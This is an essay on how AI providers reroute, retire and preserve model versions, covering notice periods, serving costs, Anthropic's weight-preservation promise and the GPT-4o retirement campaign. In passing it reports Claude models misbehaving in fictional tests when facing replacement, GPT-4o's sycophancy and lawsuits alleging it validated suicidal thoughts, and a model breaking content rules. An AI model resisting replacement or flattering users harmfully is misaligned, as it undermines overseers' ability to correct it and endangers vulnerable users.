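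Firerun's *Gemini 2.5 Calls Reroute to Gemini 3 on Dec. 1* (2026) argues that redirecting calls from an old model to a new one is worse for customers than shutting the old model down. A shutdown produces errors that engineers notice on the first day, but a redirected request usually gets a normal-looking answer from a model the customer hasn't tested. Some requests fail anyway, because the new models reject settings that the old ones accepted. Phone apps are especially exposed, since an installed app keeps calling the old model name until the user updates the app.

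That argument is convincing for software that acts on the answers, such as the insurer's, but for a homework helper, a slightly different model is surely better than an error message. In *Gemini 2.5 Flash deprecated without warning earlier than shutdown date*, several customers reported such errors months before the announced October date, and one said that its application was completely offline.

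Businesses that use a model through an intermediary also depend on that company's decisions. Retell AI (2026), a platform for building AI phone agents, scheduled its customers' automatic move from Gemini 2.5 Flash to Gemini 3.0 Flash for 25 May, six months before Google redirected the model. A version can also remain available through one service after another drops it. Google Cloud lists a retirement date of "May 19, 2027 or later" for Gemini 3.5 Flash, exactly a year after its release, so the version is apparently still available there even though another Google service stopped serving it in October.

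### Testing a version that should not have changed

Even when a request reaches the right weights, the rest of the served configuration can change. Besides the router and the classifiers, Anthropic mentions the sampling logic, which picks each next word from the model's probabilities. For example, a stricter classifier could start blocking a pharmacist's ordinary questions about overdoses even though the pharmacy has pinned its model.

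The insurer can catch this by running a few hundred of its test messages every night on the version it already uses and logging the version label returned with each answer. If the score falls and the label has changed, its requests are going to a different version. If the label is the same, the fault is probably in the serving infrastructure or the insurer's own code. The label is only the provider's claim about which version answered, which is why the developer on Vertex AI also compared outputs.

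### Moving customers off a harmful version

Suppose a provider discovers that an old snapshot, which thousands of businesses still call directly, occasionally gives dangerous medical advice. Pointing the alias to a newer version without the fault doesn't help these customers. OpenAI normally promises months of notice before retiring a model, but reserves the right to move faster if safety or compliance concerns require it. It doesn't say which faults would qualify.

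There is a fair case for letting customers decide whether to leave a faulty version they have pinned. They know what they use the model for, and bad medical advice doesn't matter to a firm that uses it only to read invoices. Forcing customers to move also replaces behaviour they have tested with behaviour they haven't, which in a hospital could be more dangerous than the original fault.

The people at risk from a pinned version are often the customer's own users, who never chose it and have probably never heard of it. The customer pays to switch to a new version but bears only part of the harm from keeping the old one, so it has a reason to delay. When the harm is serious and falls on other people, the provider should force the change.

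How much notice a provider can give before retiring a pinned version depends on how often that version causes harm. If pinned customers make 20 million calls a day and one answer in a million is dangerous, six months' notice would allow about 3,600 dangerous answers, and one week's notice would allow 140. A classifier that blocks 90% of them would reduce the six-month figure to about 360. The provider can put that classifier in front of the old weights on the first day. Customers dislike this kind of change under a fixed identifier, but here it gives them more time to test.

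A reasonable provider would email customers on the day it confirms the fault, describing it and including prompts that reproduce it, so that they can check their products within hours. It would deploy the classifier at the same time. If the fault can kill and no filter reliably catches it, the provider should end access at once, except for named customers whom an interruption would endanger more than the fault. Otherwise, a few weeks would be enough for a firm with a test set like the insurer's to change versions, though a firm without one would struggle even with six months.

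The provider should also ask customers in advance what should happen when their version goes away. The homework helper could choose an automatic redirect, while the insurer could choose to receive an error and pick a second version it has already tested.

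## Retiring a version for good

Customers can pin a version only while its provider serves it, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now end access to most new versions within two years. Few of these versions are retired because of a known fault. But a provider that has retired an old version may not be able to return to it quickly when a newer one goes wrong.

### From notice to storage

A retirement starts with a notice. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models, according to its *Model deprecations*. OpenAI promises at least six months for generally available models and three for specialised variants, but may give only two weeks for previews. Both companies email customers using the model, though Anthropic tells those who use Claude through a cloud platform to check the dates themselves.

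Providers usually name a replacement in the retirement notice, but they can change it before the old version shuts down. When OpenAI gave notice for GPT-5 in June 2026, it recommended `gpt-5.6-sol`, but by November it recommended `gpt-6.1-sol`. A firm that began testing promptly would have tested a model that was no longer OpenAI's first recommendation. In December 2025, Google recommended `gemini-3-pro` to users of Gemini 2.5 Pro. It shut down the Gemini 3 Pro preview three months later and eventually sent 2.5 Pro's traffic to Gemini 3.8 Flash. OpenAI named no replacement in its notice for the Sora 2 video models.

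Customers then have to find every place where their software calls the old model. Anthropic lets them download their usage by model and access key, and OpenAI publishes shutdown dates in a form that software can check. Some customers reach the model through an intermediary such as Make, a service for building automated workflows. Make's *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* warned users that any workflow still using Claude Sonnet 4 or Opus 4 would fail after that date.

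Retirement is harder on firms that have fine-tuned a model, which means training it further on their own examples. OpenAI shuts down fine-tuned versions together with the base model. A firm with a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 will lose it on 14 January 2027. OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning closes to its remaining customers on 6 January, after which the firm can't use it to train a substitute.

When a customer loses access to a model depends on where they use it. Microsoft scheduled the August 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o to retire on 31 March 2026 for its standard cloud deployments and on 1 October for other kinds, while OpenAI will serve the same snapshot until January 2027. OpenAI removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, according to its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, but API customers can use it until April 2027. OpenAI may also sell some developers dedicated capacity so they can keep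 using a model after its shutdown date.

Finally, the provider stores the weights or deletes them, and customers can't tell which. Google Cloud describes a retired model as "permanently deactivated", which could mean either.

### How long a version lasts

The table lists some recent and scheduled retirements from the providers' own APIs. If a model's identifier contains a date, the table uses that as the start date, although the public release may have come a few days later. For Google's last three entries, access ends when requests start going to another model.

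| Version | First available | Access ends | Months available | Days of notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 3 | 29 Feb 2024 | 5 Jan 2026 | 22 | 189 |
| Claude Haiku 3 | 7 Mar 2024 | 20 Apr 2026 | 25 | 60 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 Aug 2025 | 5 Aug 2026 | 12 | 61 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 Sep 2025 | 30 Nov 2026 | 14 | 61 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023 snapshot) | 13 Jun 2023 | 23 Oct 2026 | 40 | 184 |
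| o4-mini | 16 Apr 2025 | 23 Oct 2026 | 18 | 184 |
| GPT-5 | 7 Aug 2025 | 11 Dec 2026 | 16 | 183 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 Apr 2025 | 14 Jan 2027 | 21 | 92 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 5 Feb 2025 | 1 Jun 2026 | 16 | 103 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17 Jun 2025 | 1 Dec 2026 | 17 | 29 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 13 Aug 2026 | 8 Oct 2026 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13 Oct 2026 | 15 Dec 2026 | 2 | 14 |

Anthropic has retired eleven versions with a full date in their identifiers. Their median time in service was 14 months, and none lasted less than 12. The nine general-purpose text models that OpenAI scheduled for shutdown on 23 October 2026 had a median of 22 months, but that group includes models from 2023 and early 2024. GPT-5 will have lasted 16 months when it is retired.

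The release dates for Google's older models come from *Gemini 弃用*, the Chinese edition of the company's deprecations page. The Gemini 2.0 and 2.5 models in the table lasted about as long as GPT-5, but Gemini 3.5 Flash lasted less than five months on the same service. Google announced the deprecation of 3.7 Flash in its release notes on the day it began redirecting the traffic.

These figures exclude versions still in service, so they could understate a typical lifetime. The effect is probably small for Anthropic, because only two of the 18 identifiers it still serves are more than a year old. Anthropic also gives each active model an earliest retirement date, normally one year after release. This date is more useful for planning than a 60-day notice, because customers know it before they build anything on the model.

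Notice periods for retiring models have become shorter. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic gave about six months' notice for Claude 2 and Claude Opus 3, but it has given 60 to 62 days for every retirement announced since December 2025. Two months seems to have been unusual before, since an earlier edition of Anthropic's *Model Deprecations* justified Claude 1's 60 days by the model's limited use. OpenAI gave three months' notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, although its policy promises six for generally available models, and its notice doesn't explain the difference.

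ChatGPT users can get much less notice. In an August 2025 statement quoted by Willison, OpenAI promised "plenty of notice" if it ever deprecated GPT-4o. OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would remove the model from ChatGPT on 13 February, 15 days later.

### The cost of keeping old versions

Anthropic says it retires models to make room for new ones. In Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), it explains that the cost and complexity of keeping models available "scales roughly linearly with the number of models we serve". A simplified formula shows why:

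cost = (versions × fixed cost per version) + (requests × cost per request)

If customers spread the same requests over ten versions instead of one, the computing needed to answer them changes little, provided the versions are similar and all busy. But the overhead of keeping the versions available becomes ten times as large. Each version needs chips with its weights loaded, and spare copies in case some fail. Engineers also have to check that each version still works whenever they change the serving software, and they have more versions to examine when an infrastructure fault appears.

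Suppose one copy of a model takes 16 chips and the provider keeps two copies in each of three regions. That version occupies 96 chips even if hardly anyone uses it, and ten such versions occupy 960 chips that could otherwise run the newest model. Little-used versions also waste capacity, because their chips have too few requests to process together.

The number of versions in service is roughly the number released each year multiplied by the years each one stays. Sixteen of the 18 identifiers Anthropic serves date from 2026. At that pace, keeping every release for one year means serving about 16, and keeping each for three years means about 48. (The number of separate models is somewhat smaller, since Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share their weights.) A company that releases more often must retire models sooner or give a larger share of its chips to old ones.

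However, a cost that grows linearly can still be small. Anthropic has not published the cost per model, so outsiders can't tell whether keeping five old models for researchers would be a serious burden. It would probably take a small share of the company's computing power, but the chips and engineers involved could earn more on other work.

A provider can keep an old version available for less than it costs to serve it to everyone at full speed. It could load the model only on request, so that researchers might wait an hour for it while the chips do other work. It could also charge the people who want the model, as OpenAI does with dedicated capacity, or limit who can use it. On 18 September 2026, Google restricted its Gemini 2.5 models to people who had already used them, saying that this would preserve capacity.

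### Retirement as a correction

A developer can also retire a version because it is harmful or poorly protected, but developers rarely give this reason in official notices. OpenAI attributed its 2025 and 2026 API retirements to declining use, reliability and a wish to make choosing a model easier. None of the three companies cited a harmful fault in the model in its 2026 API retirement notices. The retirement dates also look routine, since a developer that thought Opus 4.1 was dangerous probably would not have kept serving it for a year.

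Companies that face lawsuits have reason not to admit fault, so these notices are weak evidence about motives. GPT-4o is the clearest documented case. OpenAI publicly cited dwindling use, but *Inside OpenAI's Decision to Kill the AI Model That People Loved*, a Wall Street Journal article republished by To Vima, reports that the company also found the model's potential for harm difficult to contain, according to people briefed on the decision. The article also reports that GPT-4o remained sycophantic after the April 2025 rollback. If OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT as a correction, the correction was partial, because two older snapshots stay in the API for another eleven months.

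Few other cases are on public record. Microsoft's Tay and Meta's Galactica were corrections, and so were the models that the FTC ordered companies to delete, although the fault in those cases was how the companies had obtained the data. GPT-6.1 Astra doesn't count, because OpenAI cancelled it before any customer had it. Developers may use retirement this way more often than they admit.

There is also evidence that developers leave flawed older versions in service. Scott's *When AI Fails, Who Decides Whether to Pull the Plug?* describes tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 readily broke one of Anthropic's own content rules. Anthropic still lists the model as active, with retirement no earlier than February 2027. The fault was not among the most serious, and a filter might address it better than a shutdown. But customers who stay on an older version can miss protections that later versions have.

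For the most serious kinds of misuse, Anthropic assesses models under its weaker ASL-2 protections separately from those under the stricter ASL-3. Weaker protections may be enough for a less capable model. If that judgement changes, the developer has to strengthen the protections or end access. Ending access is often cheaper for an old version with few users, because designing and testing a new safeguard takes about as much work for ten thousand users as for ten million.

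### Losing the version a rollback needs

Retiring a version ends the provider's exposure to its faults, but it can leave the provider with no earlier version to return to if a later release is bad. Google's recent schedules allow little time for a slow fault to appear before the previous version is retired. It released Gemini 3.8 Flash on 2 September 2026 and redirected 3.7 Flash 36 days later. It made Gemini 4 Carbon generally available on 10 November and will redirect Gemini 4 Argon on 15 December, according to Releasebot. If a fault in Carbon appeared in January, Google would have to bring Argon back into service before it could roll back, unless it had kept Argon running internally.

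Anthropic's one-year minimum gives more protection. Anthropic gave notice for Sonnet 4.5 two days after releasing Sonnet 5.5, but Sonnet 5, the immediate predecessor, will remain available until at least June 2027. Customers can therefore roll back to Sonnet 5 if a fault began with Sonnet 5.5. But if Anthropic discovered in December 2026 that a fault had begun with Sonnet 4.6 and persisted in Sonnet 5 and Sonnet 5.5, the last Sonnet without the fault would be 4.5, which customers lost on 30 November.

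A developer can reduce this risk by basing retirement on what it knows about the successor as well as on a schedule. It could keep the predecessor ready until the new version has been in service longer than the slowest faults in past versions took to surface. It could also keep one version from before each major change in training, since a fault caused by that change may affect every later model.

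A developer that has kept a model's weights may still be unable to serve the model soon. A trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, take up two terabytes and fit on a portable drive. But to run the model for millions of people, the developer also needs available chips, compatible software and the rest of the configuration the model was served with. The delays below are rough estimates for a large model.

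| State of the old version | Work needed to restore it | Likely delay |
|---|---|---|
| Serving a small share of traffic | Add chips and redirect users | Hours to a day |
| Stored with its full configuration and recently tested | Free chips, load the model and repeat the tests | Days |
| Only the weights stored | Rebuild the configuration and adapt it to current hardware | Weeks or longer |
| Deleted | Train another model, which will differ from the old one | Months |

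Restoring a stored version gets harder as the systems around it change. In October 2026, for example, Anthropic removed three settings from the latest version of its API that customers had used to control how randomly a model chooses its words. Software written for an old Claude model may rely on those settings. Engineers restoring that model would have to support the old API or ask customers to change their code during an emergency.

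Retirement also makes it harder to find out what went wrong. Outsiders can't run new tests on a retired version, so the public depends on the developer's own account of the fault. Developers could give outside investigators access on request for some years afterward. Investigators wouldn't need fast responses or guaranteed service, so this would cost far less than keeping the model open to everyone.

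### Anthropic's promise to preserve weights

In November 2025, Anthropic committed to keeping the weights of every model it has publicly released, and of future models it uses heavily internally, for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview each model before retirement, store the transcripts with a report on the model's deployment, and record any preferences the model expresses about future models, though it did not promise to act on those preferences.

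Anthropic gave four reasons to be careful about retiring models. Some users value particular models, and researchers need old ones for comparison. In tests using fictional scenarios, some Claude models have misbehaved when faced with replacement. The last reason, which Anthropic called the most speculative, is that models might have preferences or experiences that matter morally.

Anthropic tried the interview on Claude Sonnet 3.6. The model's answers were mostly neutral about its retirement, but they included requests for a standard interview process and more support for users attached to a retiring model. The company then wrote a standard protocol and published guidance for those users.

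Claude Opus 3, retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through the full process. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, paying users of the Claude app could keep using it, and others could apply for API access. Anthropic made this exception because users and researchers found the model's character compelling, and because it had been the company's best-aligned model when it came out in March 2024. Anthropic did not promise the same for other models.

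In its interview, Opus 3 also expressed interest in sharing its reflections outside ordinary conversations. Anthropic suggested a blog and planned to post the model's essays weekly for at least three months. Staff would review each essay but not edit it. Anthropic admits such interviews are an imperfect guide to a model's preferences because the context can bias the answers. An enthusiastic reply to a company's suggestion is particularly weak evidence that the model prefers what was suggested.

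The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models* criticises this approach, arguing that vulnerable people already attribute consciousness to chatbots and that official talk of a model's well-being encourages them for the sake of publicity. This is a reasonable objection to the blog, but a weaker one to keeping weights or giving researchers access, which would be worthwhile even if models had no welfare. The welfare argument for storage is also incomplete, because if ending a model's activity did harm it, storing the weights would help only if someone ran them again.

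In *On model weight preservation*, the mathematician Haggstrom accepts the welfare concern as a reasonable precaution but rejects the argument based on how models behave in tests. He argues that a company that shapes its policy around how a model might react to replacement should not have deployed that model. That is a sensible rule for future releases, but for models already in service, storing the weights is a cheap precaution. Anthropic says it also tries to train away the behaviour seen in tests.

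Haggstrom's other objection concerns models found after release to have extremely dangerous abilities, such as helping to construct biological weapons. He thinks the developer may need to delete such a model's weights, because thieves might steal the stored copy or an AI system might copy it out. Anthropic's promise contains no exception for this case. As a compromise, a reader of the essay suggested keeping the weights offline in a secure facility where researchers can study the fault, and setting a date for deleting them.

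Keeping an offline copy of a dangerous model's weights in a facility seems better than deleting them at once, unless the facility's security is in doubt. If the developer deleted the weights, investigators would lose the best evidence of how the danger arose, and the developer could still train a similar model from the same data and code. The offline copy would be slow to restore, but nobody should want to roll back to such a model.

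OpenAI and Google make no comparable promise on their deprecation pages. OpenAI commits to giving notice and sometimes sells continued access, and Google publishes dates and replacements. Either company may well keep its old weights, since storing them would cost little and would be useful for its own research. But a customer or regulator can't count on it, and neither company has said publicly how quickly it could put a retired version back into service.

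## Users attached to a retired model

Businesses that lose a model version mostly want a replacement that does the same job, but some ChatGPT users wanted GPT-4o itself, because they had built their working habits around it or had come to think of it as a friend. They campaigned for more than a year to keep it, and in August 2025 they got OpenAI to bring it back within days of removing it. A developer can finish replacing a flawed version only if the people who depend on it are willing to switch, and GPT-4o is the best-documented case of users who refused to switch.

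### Removal, return and retirement

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, longer by Wu's count than any other model since the original. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it made the new model the default and removed most users' access to GPT-4o at once. During the launch demonstration, the company had GPT-4o write its own eulogy.

Users objected within hours, many of them in a Reddit question session with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位) recounts their campaign in *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026). In the campaign's only success, Altman agreed that Plus subscribers could keep choosing GPT-4o, and said OpenAI would watch usage before deciding how long to offer older models.

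In its retirement notice of 29 January 2026, OpenAI said it had restored GPT-4o because some paying users needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming and preferred the model's warmth and conversational style. It said their feedback had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let users pick a base style such as "Friendly" and adjust warmth and enthusiasm. OpenAI said it could now retire GPT-4o because these improvements were in place and only 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

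The 0.1% figure is hard to interpret. A petition of 2 February pointed out that ChatGPT had been switching people to GPT-5 automatically for months. Paying users who wanted GPT-4o had to switch back by hand, and free users couldn't choose it. If the figure refers to all users, and one user in twenty pays, then 2% of those who had the choice were still choosing GPT-4o. For every 100 million daily users, 0.1% is 100,000 people.

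OpenAI removed GPT-4o on 13 February and moved existing conversations to newer models. According to OpenAI, business and education customers could still use it in custom GPTs (chatbots that customers configure for a task) for another seven weeks, until 3 April.

On 28 February, more than thirty people held a vigil outside OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters, with hundreds of paper cranes. The main petition to keep GPT-4o had 23,930 signatures by 11 October, but by then some campaigners were asking only that OpenAI publish the weights or promise not to delete them. 量子位 reports that OpenAI had not replied. People with API access can still pay to use older snapshots of GPT-4o until 14 January 2027, according to Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026).

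### Work and attachment in the first protest

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) covers the English-language posts on X that carried the hashtag #keep4o between 6 and 14 August 2025, a total of 1,482 posts from 381 accounts. Two researchers read and coded all of them.

About 13% of the posts described relying on GPT-4o for work, and 27% described an emotional attachment to it. One person called the model a partner in a creative business and said losing it without notice was a huge blow. Another, who had named the chatbot Rui, wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui."

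Ninety-three posts, nearly half of those about work, expressed both kinds of reliance. A migration guide may therefore not be enough for many of the people who used the model for work.

Lai also tested whether the loss of choice turned complaints into a protest about rights. Among posts that mentioned losing a choice, 27.7% also used language about rights, consent or a say in decisions, compared with 14.9% of the others. Language about grief and friendship did not clearly differ between the two groups. Of the 31 posts with the strongest wording, such as "forced" or "imposed", 16 made claims about rights.

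This is suggestive at best, because the measure relies on word lists, and someone who writes "forced" may be more likely to write "rights" anyway. But it fits what OpenAI did. The company was running the old model the day before and could have left it in the menu, so users had good reason to see the removal as a decision about them.

### What the campaign asked for

Wu's study covers a longer period and far more posts, with 61,846 posts in 38 languages from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. A language model sorted the 57,419 posts that were clear enough to classify. About 40% gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o or opposing changes to it, and each post could count towards two kinds of reason.

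Among the posts with a reason, trust and the continuity of a relationship appeared in 37%, the style or quality of the answers in 31%, users' rights in 29%, and the lack of an equal alternative in 28%. Appeals to wider public or ethical values appeared in 25%, and personalised support or a history of working together in 11%.

Almost half of the classified posts made a specific demand. The table shows how common each demand was among those 27,560 posts.

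| Demand | Share of posts with a demand |
|---|---|
| OpenAI should explain its decisions and answer for them | 46% |
| Restore GPT-4o or keep it available | 42% |
| Stop routing conversations elsewhere or restricting the model | 21% |
| Give users control over which model they use | 20% |
| Stop portraying users as addicted or deluded | 13% |
| Recognise the rights and welfare of users or AI | 12% |
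| Provide fair notice and an adequate replacement | 12% |
| Preserve the model or allow independent use | 4% |
| Compensate users | 1% |

More than half of the posts that made a demand did not ask for the model back. OpenAI could have met several of the demands in these posts and still retired GPT-4o, since explaining a decision or giving longer notice doesn't require any chips after the shutdown date.

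The sample can't show what GPT-4o's users thought in general, because people who were glad to see the model go had little reason to post under #keep4o. The accounts averaged ten posts each, so a few very active people could shift the percentages. The coding is also uncertain. GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the disputed model, did most of it, and Wu had so far checked the coding of the reasons, on a sample of 200 posts, but not of the demands. Agreement between one human reader and the majority vote of five models ranged from 0.52 to 0.80 on the six main reasons, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The study is good evidence of the range of complaints, but small gaps between categories mean little.

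### Replika and Soulmate

Users had grieved for chatbots before. In February 2023, Luka abruptly removed erotic roleplay from its AI companion app, Replika, after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about minors. The change also affected adult subscribers outside Italy, some of whom experienced it as a romantic rejection.

*Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes a study by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues that compared this episode with the launch of GPT-5. They classified 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after each change. Negative posts rose from 13% to 38% on the Replika forum and from 20% to 33% on the ChatGPT forum. Users on both forums said their chatbot felt "gone" or had become someone else. Of the posts about this kind of loss, about 20% on the Replika forum and 15% on the ChatGPT forum also mentioned mental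 health, with words such as "depressed" or "can't cope".

These figures describe what people wrote, and De Freitas notes that they are not clinical assessments. Reddit users are also more likely than most to use Replika heavily. Still, the case matters for anyone planning a correction, because some people felt they had lost a partner when one feature was removed, even though the app and its companions remained available.

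Soulmate, another companion app, closed altogether. In a 2024 study summarised by Lai, Jaime Banks found that users described the end as a deletion, a departure or a death. Those who saw their companion as ideas or data tried to recreate it on another service, while those who thought it belonged to that one app mourned it as dead. Many GPT-4o users seem to have held the second view. Lai found few accounts of people moving their companion elsewhere, and the user who wrote about Rui had ruled that out.

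### Whether the newer models had less empathy

Campaigners often said that OpenAI's newer models had lost GPT-4o's empathy. Keeman and Keeman tested this in *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), using 14 scripted conversations written by a clinical psychologist. Eight concerned mental health, including suicidal thoughts and panic attacks, and six resembled conversations with a companion. Each script had ten user messages, and the researchers ran it five times on each of three OpenAI models. An AI judge scored all 2,100 replies out of 10 for six qualities. The average scores for the three most relevant qualities follow.

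| Quality | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Recognising a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The differences in empathy were no larger than chance could produce. If the 70 conversations per model were independent, the margin of error on the difference between GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini would be about 0.2 points, which would rule out a large fall in whatever the judge was measuring. The other two differences were statistically significant. GPT-5-mini was better at detecting danger but more likely to give advice that should come from a professional. On panic attacks, it scored 7.64 for advice, against 9.68 for GPT-4o.

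Keeman and Keeman suggest that people remembered GPT-4o's best moments because its replies varied more. This explanation is weak because o4-mini's empathy scores varied even more and nobody campaigned for it. They reply that few people chatted with o4-mini, which may be true, but their data can't show it.

The study does not settle the matter, for several reasons. No human experts checked the judge's scores, and the first author founded the company that runs the scoring tool. The scores cluster near the top of the scale, so the judge may not distinguish a good reply from an exceptional one. GPT-5-mini is the smallest model of its generation, while many ChatGPT users moved to GPT-5 or GPT-5.2. The researchers used GPT-4o through the API, so they probably tested an older snapshot than the version people missed.

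The study makes it harder to claim that the newer models ignored people's feelings. But a reply can acknowledge someone's distress well and still have the wrong rhythm or sense of humour for a person who has talked to another model every evening for a year. Wu's category for style and response quality would include that complaint, which a clinical empathy score might not reflect.

### The argument that attachment blocks correction

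Users want most faults corrected. If a new version gets sums wrong, the people who notice will ask for the old one back. But many people enjoy a chatbot that agrees too readily, while a few come to harm when it endorses a delusion or fails to challenge their despair. Making the chatbot more agreeable may increase both groups, so the version that most needs withdrawing may also be the hardest to withdraw, because more users want to keep it.

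Users in OpenAI's A/B test liked the flattering update of April 2025. Keeman and Keeman cite a researcher's warning that a model trained for emotional attunement can also lead people to oppose its retirement. Some OpenAI staff apparently saw GPT-4o this way. Wu records that in November 2025 a member of OpenAI's technical staff, who posts as "roon", called GPT-4o "an insufficiently aligned model" and hoped it would die soon.

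The timing of complaints adds to the pressure to restore a model. In August 2025, the protest began within hours of the removal, while the first major lawsuit over a death came 19 days after it. A company that acts on the first complaints will restore the model before hearing from the people it harmed, some of whom will never contact the company.

OpenAI's August reversal fits this argument, but the February 2026 retirement fits it less well, because OpenAI went ahead even though, according to Wu, posting peaked around that time. Attachment seems to have only delayed the correction, by about six months. OpenAI may have been able to resist in February because few people still chose the model, or because the lawsuits had changed its view of the risk.

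The harmful trait and the valued one may also be partly separable, though the argument assumes they are the same. In Keeman and Keeman's scripts, GPT-5-mini recognised crises more reliably than GPT-4o without scoring lower on empathy, so a warm chatbot does not have to miss signs of danger. If a developer can remove the blind agreement and keep the warmth, it can correct the fault and still give most people what they want. Evidence from one AI judge is too weak to show that OpenAI managed this, but it is a reason for developers to try before concluding that satisfying attached users conflicts with safety.

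If every protest counts as proof that a model has manipulated its users, no complaint about its retirement can be legitimate. A fairer test is whether the complaint would make sense coming from someone with no attachment to the model. For example, an insurer that had built its claims system on a model would have good reason to be angry if it lost the model overnight.

### The users' case

Much of what GPT-4o's users said passes this test. Their strongest complaint is about notice. They had none in August 2025 and 15 days in February 2026, although Altman had promised "plenty of notice". OpenAI has since given more. Its *Model Release Notes* announced on 28 May 2026 that GPT-4.5 would leave ChatGPT after 30 days and o3 after 90, both because few people used them. If OpenAI also retired GPT-4o because of low usage, it had no obvious need to hurry. If it retired the model because it was dangerous,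 it had grounds for speed but should have said so, and its decision to bring the model back in August 2025 is harder to explain.

Their complaint about lost working methods is also reasonable. People learn how a model responds and write prompts to suit it, and some of that effort is wasted when the model changes. OpenAI accepted this when it said that some users had needed more time. Its *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* says that enterprise and education customers can switch on selected older models for a limited period while they adapt. People on personal plans, such as freelance writers, have the same problem but get less help with it.

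The complaint that OpenAI offered no equal replacement is harder to judge. The newer models were probably better on average for ordinary tasks, but that doesn't help someone whose particular use got worse. For a person who wanted Rui, no replacement could be equal, however good it was. That can't reasonably oblige OpenAI to keep a version available forever, since any attached user could then veto any retirement. OpenAI could still owe these users time and a clear explanation, and judging by Wu's figures, many would probably have valued both.

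### Whether OpenAI should have withdrawn GPT-4o sooner

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide on 11 April 2025, sued OpenAI on 26 August. They allege that ChatGPT validated their son's suicidal thoughts over several months and that the company knowingly put profit above safety when it launched GPT-4o, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Altman Sued Over ChatGPT’s Role in Teen’s Suicide* (2025). Another family alleges that ChatGPT refused to answer their son's questions about drugs until OpenAI released GPT-4o. Engadget's *Family sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT advice led to accidental overdose* reports that they also accuse it of coaching him to mix substances on 31 May 2025. In November, plaintiffs filed seven more suits, alleging that GPT-4o had emotionally manipulated people in long conversations.

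These are the families' allegations, and OpenAI has every reason to contest them. Raine died two weeks before OpenAI released the flattering update, and the alleged drug advice of 31 May came a month after the company had rolled that update back. If the families are right, serious harm occurred under versions of GPT-4o that OpenAI considered acceptable, and returning to the previous version in April did not solve the problem.

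Both events also came before August 2025, so the decision to bring GPT-4o back can't have caused either of them. That decision has to be judged on what OpenAI knew at the time. Wu notes that in late August OpenAI itself listed reduced "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" as one of GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o. By then it also knew of the Raine allegations. It kept offering GPT-4o for more than five months afterward, although from September it routed some sensitive conversations to other models.

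In one of Keeman and Keeman's scripts, which resembles the conversations in the lawsuits, a 17-year-old tells the chatbot about their history of self-harm. In the second and third replies, GPT-4o averaged 3.6 out of 10 for recognising the crisis and missed it in two of the five runs, while GPT-5-mini never averaged below 7.8. Five runs of one script can't establish a rate, but the results are consistent with OpenAI's statement.

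Usage was a poor guide to how long the model should stay available. If an overly agreeable chatbot put 1% of its 100 million users at risk, but 10% of the 100,000 who went out of their way to choose it, that smaller group would still contain 10,000 people at risk. The proportion of users at risk can therefore rise as usage falls. The people who switched back to GPT-4o every day were plausibly more attached to it than average, although no published data show how many were vulnerable.

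Removing a model abruptly can also hurt vulnerable people, as the Reddit posts about GPT-5 and Replika suggest, so bringing the old model back briefly in August was defensible. OpenAI could have limited access to adults who already used it, announced an end date, and routed sensitive conversations to a safer model from the first day. An open-ended return whose length depends on the model's popularity is much harder to defend.

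### Easing a withdrawal

Providers have tried several ways of making a retirement easier, and each suits a different kind of user.

| Measure | Whom it helps most | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Longer notice | People who have to rebuild their working methods | Everyone stays exposed to any fault for longer |
| Export of chat history | People who believe another model can continue the relationship | The text moves but the model does not |
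| Paid access to the old version | People who want that exact version | It keeps the fault in front of the most attached users |
| Adjustable style | People who mainly miss a tone | Users may turn a harmful trait back up |

On 15 July 2026, at least two major chatbot platforms in China removed the humanlike characters that users had created, in a large and painful test of notice and export. New rules that took effect the same day forbid services to encourage emotional dependence and ban virtual partners for minors. For *我的AI恋人，消失在这个夏天*, 姜 (2026) spoke to more than ten people who had lost a companion.

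A graduate student saw the notice on 3 July, 12 days before the removal. The platform suggested taking screenshots or moving selected conversations to a separate app, but the student's companion was a public character someone else had made, so the transfer did not work. Other users exported more than a million characters of conversation and loaded them into software on their own computers. Some refused to move because they thought the companion would be a different one even with all its memories. A restaurant owner in Shandong carried on as usual until the last evening, then sent a message about dinner and received a notice that the character no longer existed.

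These interviews can't show how most users fared, but they show why an export button is not enough. An export should include characters that other people made, and users should not have to copy two years of messages by hand. Even an export that met both conditions would not help users who think the companion and the model are the same thing.

Continued access suits those people better, but it may also prolong their distress. *“Death” of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) analysed posts from communities of AI-companion users and found that reactions depended partly on how final the loss seemed. Users who think a loss is reversible can get stuck trying to bring the old personality back. OpenAI's reversal in August 2025 gave GPT-4o's users good reason to think their loss was reversible. A provider that intends to end access for good should therefore probably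 give one date and keep to it. According to the study, no platform has deliberately designed how such relationships end.

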